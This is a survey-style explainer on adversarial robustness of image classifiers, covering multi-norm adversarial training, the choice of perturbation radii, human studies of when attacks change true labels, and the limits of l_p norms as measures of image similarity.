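Since each ball includes perturbations that the others exclude, a network can resist attacks in one norm and fail in another. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* measures this on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii. Union accuracy is the share of samples that the network classifies correctly under the attacks in all three norms. These figures are for a small ResNet and the ordinary training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent:

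| Training samples | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | 45.8% | 58.2% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| l_2 | 25.9% | 65.5% | 25.0% | 20.5% |
| l_1 | 17.1% | 59.2% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| l_infinity and l_1 | 40.8% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 40.4% |

The dual norms may explain this, because training on l_infinity samples lowers the l_1 norm of the input gradient, while training on l_1 samples lowers its largest entry. For example, a gradient with a single entry of 1 has an l_1 norm of 1, while a gradient with a hundred entries of 0.1 has an l_1 norm of 10. The network with the first gradient is therefore ten times as robust to l_infinity attacks, but it is ten times as vulnerable to l_1 attacks because its gradient's largest entry is ten times as large.

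The failure is more severe in some designs than in others. In the same experiments, a vision transformer trained only on l_infinity samples had 32.6% accuracy against l_1 attacks and 31.0% against l_infinity attacks. Its union accuracy was 28.1%, close to the 29.6% it reached when trained on both norms.

*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. On average, their worst-case accuracy across several norms was 23.5 percentage points lower than their accuracy against l_infinity attacks alone.

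Proofs of robustness do not carry over well from one norm to another. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) count a sample as robust only if a program can prove that no point in the ball around it changes the network's answer. On CIFAR-10, with an l_infinity radius of 8/255 and an l_2 radius of 0.5, a network trained for l_infinity proofs was provably robust in l_2 on 6.0% of samples, and one trained for l_2 proofs was provably robust in l_infinity on 0%.

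### The trade-off of Tramèr and Boneh

Better training might seem to be enough to make a network robust in every norm. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data this is impossible. They study a simple task in which the label y is 1 or −1 and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with high probability and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is random noise with variance 1 around a mean of yη, where η is small and proportional to 1/√d.

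Suppose d = 10,000, η = 0.02, and the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature makes the same predictions under any l_infinity perturbation smaller than 1. But an l_1 perturbation of length 2 can flip that feature between 1 and −1, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 5%.

A classifier that adds up the weak features has the opposite problem. For y = 1, their sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. An l_1 perturbation of length 2 moves the sum by at most 2, which rarely changes its sign. An l_infinity perturbation of 2η = 0.04 moves it by 400, so its mean becomes −200 and the classifier is almost always wrong.

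Combining the strong and weak features does not protect a classifier against both attacks. An l_infinity attack on the class y = 1 can shift all the weak features by −2η, so that they look like those of the class y = −1 while the strong feature still indicates y = 1. An l_1 attack on the class y = −1 can flip the strong feature and leave the weak ones unchanged. Both attacks produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, but with opposite correct labels. Any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least 50%, which is the rate for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

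Tramèr and Boneh caution that their data are much simpler than real images, so the theorem does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable in practice. In their experiments, however, networks trained against several kinds of attack usually made 5 to 10% more errors than networks trained against each kind alone. Gradient masking made the trade-off worse on MNIST. A network trained on l_1, l_2 and l_infinity samples appeared to resist l_1 and l_2 attacks, but attacks that used no gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%.

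Two strategies for training on several norms, "max" and "avg", both run a separate attack for each norm. The "max" strategy trains on whichever altered input has the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them.

### Multi steepest descent

The separate attacks in these strategies cannot use one another's progress. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replace them with one attack, multi steepest descent (MSD), which considers every norm at each step:

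1. Compute the input gradient at the current perturbation.
2. For each norm, take the steepest step from that perturbation and project the result onto that norm's ball. The l_1 step changes several values instead of one.
3. Compute the loss at the three resulting points and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.
4. Repeat from step 1.

Suppose the current perturbation changes a single value by 0.3. The l_infinity step cuts that change back to 8/255, while the l_1 step can keep it and add more. MSD takes whichever step gives the higher loss. The perturbation can therefore leave one ball while staying in another, but it is inside at least one ball after every step.

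Each step needs only one backward pass because all three options use the same gradient. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, estimate that training with MSD takes about twice as long as training on one norm, and that the max strategy takes nearly three times as long.

In 2020, MSD reached 47.0% union accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for the simpler combinations, with radii of 0.03 for l_infinity, 0.5 for l_2 and 12 for l_1. On MNIST, with radii of 0.3, 2 and 10 for the same norms, MSD reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for the best earlier method.

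MSD's advantage over the max strategy on CIFAR-10 disappeared when Croce and Hein retrained both methods and tested them at an l_infinity radius of 8/255. MSD averaged 43.9% and the max strategy 44.0%. The slightly larger radius cannot explain why the gap closed, since both methods were tested at it. The original difference probably depended on how the networks were trained and tested.

### Why two norms can cover a third

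In the last row of the CIFAR-10 table above, the network trained on l_infinity and l_1 samples reached 64.9% accuracy against l_2 attacks, almost as high as the network trained on l_2 samples. Croce and Hein had predicted something like this from the shapes of the balls.

Suppose a classifier is right everywhere in the l_1 and l_infinity balls. The largest l_2 ball that fits inside their union has radius:

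√(ε_∞² + (ε₁ − ε_∞)² / (n − 1))

For the usual CIFAR-10 radii this is 0.22, less than half of the l_2 radius of 0.5. But if the classifier is linear, its decision boundary is flat. A flat boundary that leaves both balls on the correct side also leaves every straight line between them on that side. These lines fill the convex hull of the two balls, and the largest l_2 ball inside the hull has radius:

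ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε_∞ − a + a²), where a is the fractional part of ε₁/ε_∞

Here ε₁/ε_∞ is 382.5 and a is 0.5, so the radius is 0.61. A linear classifier that is robust in both balls is therefore also robust at the usual l_2 radius.

Although deep networks are not linear, there is evidence that they behave similarly to linear models in this respect. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that combine a fraction of the l_1 radius with the remaining fraction of the l_infinity radius. Varying the fraction lets these attacks reach every point in the convex hull of the two balls. Their CIFAR-10 networks were as robust to these mixed attacks as to attacks that could use either norm but not both.

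Croce and Hein used the idea to make training cheaper. Their method, E-AT, uses only l_1 or l_infinity samples in each batch. They started with a CIFAR-10 network trained on l_infinity samples, whose union accuracy was 7.7%, and trained it for three more epochs:

| Method | l_2 accuracy | Union accuracy | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 68.1% | 42.2% | 160 seconds |
| MSD | 67.1% | 42.6% | 306 seconds |
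| Max strategy | 67.0% | 42.2% | 466 seconds |

By the same argument, E-AT should fail when the l_2 radius is far above 0.61, because robustness in the other two balls is then not enough. Jiang and Singh tested a radius of 1.5 with networks trained from scratch. E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for the max strategy, which, unlike E-AT, trains on l_2 samples.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

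Jiang and Singh set the mark for later work in 2024. Their method, RAMP, fine-tunes a network that is already robust in one norm. When the network classifies the l_infinity version of an image correctly, a penalty pushes its output on the l_1 version towards the same answer. The table compares their results with later ones:

| Work | Data | Union accuracy | Strongest rival in the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|
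| Jiang and Singh (2024) | CIFAR-10, large network and extra data | 53.3% | 51.6% |
| Jiang and Singh (2024) | ImageNet, transformer | 29.1% | 23.4% |
| *Generalist++* (2025) | CIFAR-100 | 33.4% | Below 29.4% |
| *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) | CIFAR-100 | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| *Robust CurveMoE* | ImageNet-100 | 39.7% | 37.5% |

The two CIFAR-100 results are not a fair comparison of the methods. The strongest rivals' results also differ widely, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in the networks and tests. *Robust CurveMoE*, which routes each input to specialised parts of the network, beat MSD by three points on CIFAR-100 and almost four on ImageNet-100.

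On CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, the highest union accuracy in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* was 40.6%. That is well below the 53.3% from 2024, but the network was smaller and had no extra training data. On 2,000 ImageNet images, the paper's best result was 20.2%.

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, add a penalty on correlations between a network's weights to the training method of Jiang and Singh. They report the best union accuracy so far at two other sets of CIFAR-10 radii:

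| Radii (l_infinity, l_2, l_1) | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Union | Jiang and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% | 37.1% |

Changing the radii moves the result by more than 22 points, while the gains over Jiang and Singh are less than one point. At an l_infinity radius of 2/255, a corner of the ball is only 0.43 from the center in l_2 distance. The l_2 ball of radius 0.5 therefore contains the entire l_infinity ball, so a test with three norms effectively covers only two.

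## How large the allowed disturbance should be

The choice of radius needs a reason because it strongly affects a network's score. A tester who chooses a radius ε assumes that the true label stays the same at every point within ε of the original sample. Where that assumption is false, a model is marked wrong for recognising the new content and right for keeping the old label.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the distance at which the label first changes:

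ε*(x) = the length of the shortest perturbation that turns x into an image of another class

Let ε*(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest image that people would assign to another class, not counting images that nobody can label. A tester who assumes that every image within ε of x has the same label as x can be right only if ε is smaller than ε*(x). Computing ε*(x) would require human judgements of every nearby image, so researchers justify their choice of ε indirectly.

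### The usual radii

Most researchers use a radius because earlier papers used it. The public ranking in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses radii from earlier papers, whose authors chose them so that the true label should not change. The table lists common values for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The radius for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020).

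| Dataset | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2 | 10 | Mądry and colleagues for l_infinity, Maini and colleagues for l_2 and l_1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | Croce and colleagues for l_infinity and l_2, Croce and Hein for l_1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.5 | – | Croce and colleagues |
| SVHN | 0.031 (about 8/255) | – | – | Yang and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 2 | 255 | Croce and colleagues for l_infinity, Jiang and Singh for l_2 and l_1 |

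MNIST has no single standard. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, Yang and colleagues treat 0.1 as typical, and some defences aim for 0.4.

A shared radius is worth keeping because it lets people compare scores from different papers. The ranking marks entries that used 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses 8/255 unless it states otherwise. But the fact that a radius is conventional doesn't show that changes within it leave the correct label the same. To judge that, one has to look at the reasons people gave for particular values.

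### Sensor precision

Goodfellow and colleagues start from the way computers store images. An ordinary digital image has 256 levels per colour, so it discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should not respond to a change too small for the file to record. Their best-known ImageNet example used a radius of 0.007, which they matched to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network had rescaled the pixels.

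The argument from file precision does not depend on human judgement, but it justifies only very small radii. A radius of 8/255 is eight times the precision of the file, so a change of that size survives storage.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justifies a radius as large as 0.25 for MNIST on the grounds that the images are almost binary, with each pixel roughly meaning "ink" or "no ink". A perturbation of 0.25 leaves an ink pixel at 0.75 or more and a blank pixel at 0.25 or less, so a program could recover the digit by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. The paper adds that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. The rounding argument alone would allow any radius below 0.5, which is too large.

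### Visibility

Kurakin and colleagues tested radii of up to 128 levels out of 255 on ImageNet but limited their later experiments to 16. They chose this limit because people see perturbations of that size as slight noise, if at all, and because the attacks already succeed often enough within it. The second reason is about experimental convenience and is irrelevant to whether a perturbed image keeps its true label.

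A change that nobody can see cannot alter what people call the image, but visibility depends on the pattern as well as the radius. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment by Co and colleagues in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain print. ImageNet has classes for both. Random noise with the same radius would have meant nothing to a viewer. A radius that seems safe for noise, or for attacks on ordinary networks, may therefore still allow a recognisable pattern that changes what people call the image.

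The allowed disturbance should also depend on the dataset. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of up to 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable.

### The distance between classes

Yang and colleagues tried to replace such judgements with a measurement. For each image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using l_infinity distance. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, uses a subset of ImageNet classes.

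| l_infinity distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance within the training set | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.224 |
| Radius they treat as typical | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |

These figures exclude a handful of images. In SVHN, one image appears twice with different labels, and another is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

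Two balls of radius r cannot overlap if their centres are more than 2r apart. On CIFAR-10, half of the smallest training distance is 0.106, or 27/255, so the usual radius of 8/255 leaves plenty of room. Yang and colleagues prove that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect robust accuracy at radius r. It simply chooses the class that contains the nearest image. Suppose x belongs to class y and an attacker moves it by less than r:

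1. The altered input is less than r from class y, because x itself is in that class.
2. By the triangle inequality, it is more than 2r − r = r from every image of any other class.
3. The nearest class is therefore still y.

They conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on these datasets, and they blame current training methods for the trade-off seen in practice. But the classifier in the proof requires every image of each class, and a real classifier has only a training set. A new photograph of a cat may well be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. The robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on new ones, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers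 that generalise, and it stresses the amount of training data.

A more basic problem with using this measurement to choose a radius is that it only covers images in the dataset. The nearest possible image of another class may be much closer than the nearest one in the dataset. The distances therefore give only an upper limit on ε*(x), so we can use them to prove that a radius is too large but not that it is small enough.

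### The grey square

At an l_infinity radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey picture. Each pixel lies between 0 and 1, so changing it to mid-grey (0.5) never moves it by more than 0.5.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each can change by up to 0.5, every image can be turned into the same uniform grey square. If a classifier labels that square "cat", this change causes an error on every image of anything else. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy can therefore be at most 10%, which a model can reach by labelling everything "cat". Most models should score well below 10%, because each ball contains many other points that might fool them. At a radius of 1, the ball contains every possible image, so robust accuracy should be zero for any model that uses more than one label.

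Carlini and colleagues use this to test the attack. Suppose a paper reports 30% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5. No classifier can achieve that, so the attack must have missed adversarial samples for at least 20% of the images, even though the grey square would have fooled the model without any search. The usual causes are a badly chosen step size, too few steps or a defence that masks its gradients. The scores at smaller radii are also doubtful, because the same attack produced them.

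For this reason they recommend plotting accuracy against the radius until the attack succeeds on every image. Accuracy should never rise as the radius grows, since a larger ball contains all the points of a smaller one. A weak attack can still pass this test, because it can find the easy errors in a huge ball and miss the few that exist in a small one.

The same reasoning limits the disturbance in other norms. The grey square is at most 0.5 × √3,072 = 27.7 from any CIFAR-10 image in l_2 distance, and at most 0.5 × 3,072 = 1,536 in l_1 distance. Real images can give a tighter limit. Carlini and colleagues report that the median l_2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with another label is less than 9, while the grey square gives a limit of 14.

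Some errors become unavoidable at radii well below 0.5. Two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, so the image halfway between them is within 0.106 of both. At that radius, any classifier must fail on at least one of the two. The usual radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) is well below this, and Yang and colleagues cite work that finds no such unavoidable errors at typical radii on standard datasets. The true label could still change somewhere inside a single ball.

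### Changing the true label on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues looked directly for changes that alter an input's true label while the model's answer stays the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary attack. They call the result an "invariance adversarial example". They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust at large radii.

Their program takes a digit and searches the dataset for images of other digits, which it may shift or rotate slightly. It picks the one nearest to the original and alters the original to resemble it, within the norm limit. They made 100 images this way for each setting. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

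Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label:

| l_infinity radius | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All the evaluators agreed on the label for 98 of 100 unaltered digits. The program also ran an l_0 attack, which changed the label of 55% of the digits. The successful attacks altered an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels.

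At the standard radius of 0.3, the ball around at least a fifth of the digits contains an image that people read as a different digit. The true share may be higher, since a better search could find more. These results undermine two of the earlier arguments. The first was that the nearest MNIST images with different labels are 0.737 apart, which would allow a radius of 0.37, but the label can already change within 0.3. The second was that a program could still recover most of the original digit at a radius of 0.4 by rounding the pixels, but people saw something else in 88% of the handmade images at that radius.

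Networks trained to be robust did worst on these images. When people agreed on a new label for an image changed within a radius of 0.3, an undefended network gave that label 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that radius never did. Those percentages come from only a couple of dozen images. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at a range of radii and found that those trained at larger radii agreed less with people, even when the training radii were below 0.1.

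Even a mathematical proof of robustness does not protect against this. One network was proven to give the test set's label throughout a ball of radius 0.4 for 87% of MNIST test digits. On the 100 images made by a program for that radius, the network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but a ball of that size contains images that people label differently from the original, so the network should not give the same label throughout.

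A network can score well on MNIST by relying on superficial features, because the dataset contains no test images that would expose the mistake. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Noise with a radius of 0.4 hardly affects that count.

### Asking people about attacked photographs

MNIST digits are unusual, and Tramèr and colleagues set out to change the true label. The next step is to measure how often a standard attack accidentally changes the true label of a photograph at the usual radius.

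Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined this for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They had trained a network with 73.71% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a record at the time. It failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including about 630 that it misclassified without any attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of all 2,629 and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

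On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, roughly 25 points below their accuracy on the unaltered ones, and each person's accuracy dropped by at least 21 points. GPT-4 classified 44% of the attacked images correctly. If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown. Most of the rest were too ambiguous to label.

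| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | All images | Invalid images removed |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated average for people | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Formulas fitted to the results of many training runs also point to a similar ceiling. They predict robustness from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data, and they level off at about 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Based on these formulas, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips.

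The study is small, and all three people who examined the images worked on the project. They looked only at images on which the network had failed. The original label may no longer be correct for some of the other 7,371 images either, in which case the network was credited for wrong answers, as the certified MNIST network was. The list of invalid images applies only to this network, because an attack on another network would produce different images.

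Invalid images make up 7% of the test set and 28% of the network's errors, so nearly three quarters of the errors remain after their removal. The gap between the network and people is about 17 points with or without these images, so they don't explain why the network does worse than people, though they help to explain why nobody scores 100%.

However, the reply gets weaker as networks improve. When a network fails on more than half of the images, a few hundred doubtful ones hardly affect its score, but when it scores 74%, they make up more than a quarter of its errors. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 the margin above the standard radius is not large either. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people, slightly below the 27/255 that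 the distance between classes would allow. Some defences have nevertheless aimed for 32/255.

### A separate radius for each sample

If the true label changes at different distances for different images, a single radius will be too large for some and needlessly small for others. Ideally, each image x would have its own radius, just below the distance ε*(x) at which its true label changes. A tester could then run a minimum-norm attack and count the image as robust if its nearest adversarial example is at least ε*(x) away.

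ε*(x) is hard to find. Half the distance to the nearest differently labelled image is easy to compute but can be too large, as on MNIST. Asking people is practical for a few hundred images but not for every sample in a training set. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test set, which is a crude form of per-sample limit. It keeps 8/255 for most samples and drops those for which an attack has shown it to be too large.

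Even the correct value of ε*(x) would not solve the problem, because the ball has the wrong shape. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, a perturbation with an l_2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. If the radius is above 19, a robust model has to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. A radius below 19 excludes the noisy goldfinch, so a model can misclassify it and still count as robust.

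Tramèr and colleagues prove that replacing the norm with a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying images perfectly. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any image by choosing the nearest example.

A more modest suggested remedy is to train on images that have been automatically shifted and rotated as well as attacked. On MNIST, networks trained this way matched human labels more often, but at large radii they still did so less often than an undefended network.

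### Scores at the standard radii

The highest scores at the standard radii date from 2023 and 2024. The table's two l_infinity figures for CIFAR come from RobustBench, which lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. The others come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analyses all 186 robust models in four of RobustBench's rankings. The *VanillaBench* figures use AutoAttack alone, so a stronger attack might lower them. The last column compares the ten most robust models with the best ordinary model on unaltered images.

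| Dataset and radius | Highest robust accuracy | Average of all listed models | Accuracy lost on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity 8/255 | 73.71% | 53.44% | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 0.5 | 87.28% | 76.36% | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, l_infinity 8/255 | 42.66% | 32.12% | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet, l_infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 46.69% | 13.1 points |

The network that scored 73.71% is by Bartoldson and colleagues. In the same ranking, the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, and an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images scored 0%. Adversarial training has therefore made a large difference at this radius, but progress at the top of the ranking has slowed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same leaders for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024.

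Robust models are less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary models, partly because their architectures differ. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss was 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the l_2 norm, 7.6 on CIFAR-10 with the l_infinity norm, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

Every score is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and that limit can be several percentage points too high. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a trained network, scores 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, enough to lead the ranking. An attack that replaces the gradient of the added operation with an approximation reduced this score to 73.10%, and the same approach reduced the CIFAR-100 score from 44.78% to 42.25%. Another CIFAR-10 defence's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when its tester also used perturbations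 made on a related network.

Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a quarter of the test images and leaves out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its scores are about half a point higher than those in the ranking. The ranking also excludes models that are hard to test in a standard way, such as those that make random choices or have zero gradients almost everywhere, so it lists the best results only among models of a certain type.

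A robust accuracy of 73.71% means that the attacks found no error within 8/255 for that share of the test images. It does not measure robustness at 9/255 or in a ball of another shape, and robustness across several norms is usually much lower. A score of 100% is also the wrong target at this radius. If about 7% of the attacked images no longer match their labels, a model that scored close to 100% would probably be giving answers that people consider wrong.

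## Whether norm distance captures similarity

A well-chosen radius helps only if the norm is a sensible measure of how much an image has changed. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, split this assumption into two claims:

- Images that look alike are close in norm. If this is false, an attacker can fool a model from outside the ball with changes that hardly matter to people.
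- Images that are close in norm look alike. If this is false, the ball contains changes that people notice, and perhaps some that turn the image into something else.

The l_p distance between two images does not capture their similarity in general, because it compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position, then combines the differences without regard to where they are. Shuffling the entries of a perturbation leaves all its l_p norms the same, even if it turns a recognisable shape into noise.

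### Images that look alike but are far apart

Take a CIFAR-sized picture of vertical stripes, alternately black and white and one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. A person sees the same stripes, but all 3,072 values have changed by the full range:

| Change | l_infinity distance | l_2 distance | l_1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
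| Usual CIFAR-10 radius | 0.031 | 0.5 | 12 |
| One-pixel stripes, shifted by one pixel | 1 | 55.4 | 3,072 |
| Four-pixel stripes, shifted by one pixel | 1 | 27.7 | 768 |
| Either picture, replaced by plain grey | 0.5 | 27.7 | 1,536 |

In all three norms, the picture with one-pixel stripes is closer to a plain grey square than to its own shifted copy.

Slight rotations and shifts also produce large distances in photographs, even though photographs have broader features. Sharif and colleagues measured these changes in two small photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the l_2 distance was at least 15.83, more than 30 times the usual radius.

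Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used such changes as an attack. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width in each direction, which is three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image they tried a grid of 775 combinations:

| Network | Unaltered images | One random rotation and shift | Worst combination in the grid |
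|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, trained against l_infinity attacks | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l_infinity attacks | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Training against l_infinity attacks barely helped on CIFAR-10 and made results worse on MNIST. When the images were only shifted, the ordinary MNIST network kept 89.8% accuracy, while the l_infinity-trained network kept only 34.1%.

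People would notice a rotation of 30°, so these results concern visible changes that preserve the image's content. Networks can learn to handle such changes, but only with separate training. When Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, accuracy on the grid rose to 97.3% on MNIST, 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet.

### Equal distances that people see differently

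Suppose an attack raises and lowers alternate pixels in a small patch by 8 levels. On clear sky, where neighbouring pixels differ by a level or two, this leaves a faint checkerboard. On gravel, where neighbours already differ by 50 levels, the detail hides the same change, an effect that vision scientists call masking. The perturbation is identical in both places, so its norm is the same.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any l_p norm predicts when people notice a change. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat. They pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time, and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

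If a perturbation changes s values by the same amount a, its l_p norm is a · s^(1/p). For two patterns that change equally many values, every norm therefore predicts that people will notice both at the same a. They did not:

| Image | Values changed | Number of values | Median change when noticed, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red, at random pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red, around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
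| Panda | Red, at random pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three colours, at random pixels | 288 | 31 |

No choice of p can account for these differences. On the panda, people even noticed a change to a central square at 6 levels but a change to the whole image only at 9.5, probably because the square had a visible edge. The l_3 norm matched people's judgements best but still fitted poorly. The study used only three photographs, which is enough to rule out a perfect norm but not to establish which norm is best in general.

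Sharif and colleagues asked whether people still recognise what an image shows. They divided 399 people into groups that saw unaltered images, attacked images meant to look natural, or images altered to mislead people as well. Each person chose a label for 25 images. For the l_0 test, a researcher made the misleading digits by hand. For the other norms, they adjusted the attack to raise or lower structural similarity (SSIM), an automatic score that compares brightness, contrast and local patterns.

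| Limit | Unaltered | Meant to look natural | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l_0, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People's accuracy therefore depended heavily on the pattern, even at the same distance. But the l_2 distance is 12 times the usual radius, and the l_infinity distance is more than three times the usual radius. Sharif and colleagues accept that changes within lower limits might not mislead people, but there is some evidence that they can. Besides the invalid CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues found, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks within 8/255 on CIFAR-100 sometimes changed the class people saw.

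Three newer studies asked people to spot altered images. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed 330 people photographs of birds. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) used pairs of face photographs, with one photograph in each pair altered. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) mixed 25 altered images with 25 unaltered ones.

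| Altered images that people identified | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Over half | Over 80% | – |
| Faces | 35% | 61% | 88% |
| Mixed set | – | 27% | 42% |

The share of altered images that people identified at 8/255 ranges from 27% to over 80%. Some of this variation comes from the set-up, because changes are easier to spot when people can compare images. The bird study showed several versions of the same photograph, and the face study let people compare an image with its original. The share also depends on the attack. In a second test at 16/255, the 2026 study showed people images from four attacks and asked them to pick the half that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from two others.

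### Attacks with no norm limit

Some attacks drop the limit on distance and recolour objects or redraw parts of the picture. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reported that people could hardly tell its recoloured photographs from the originals. When shown both versions for three seconds, they chose the recoloured one as more realistic 47.6% of the time.

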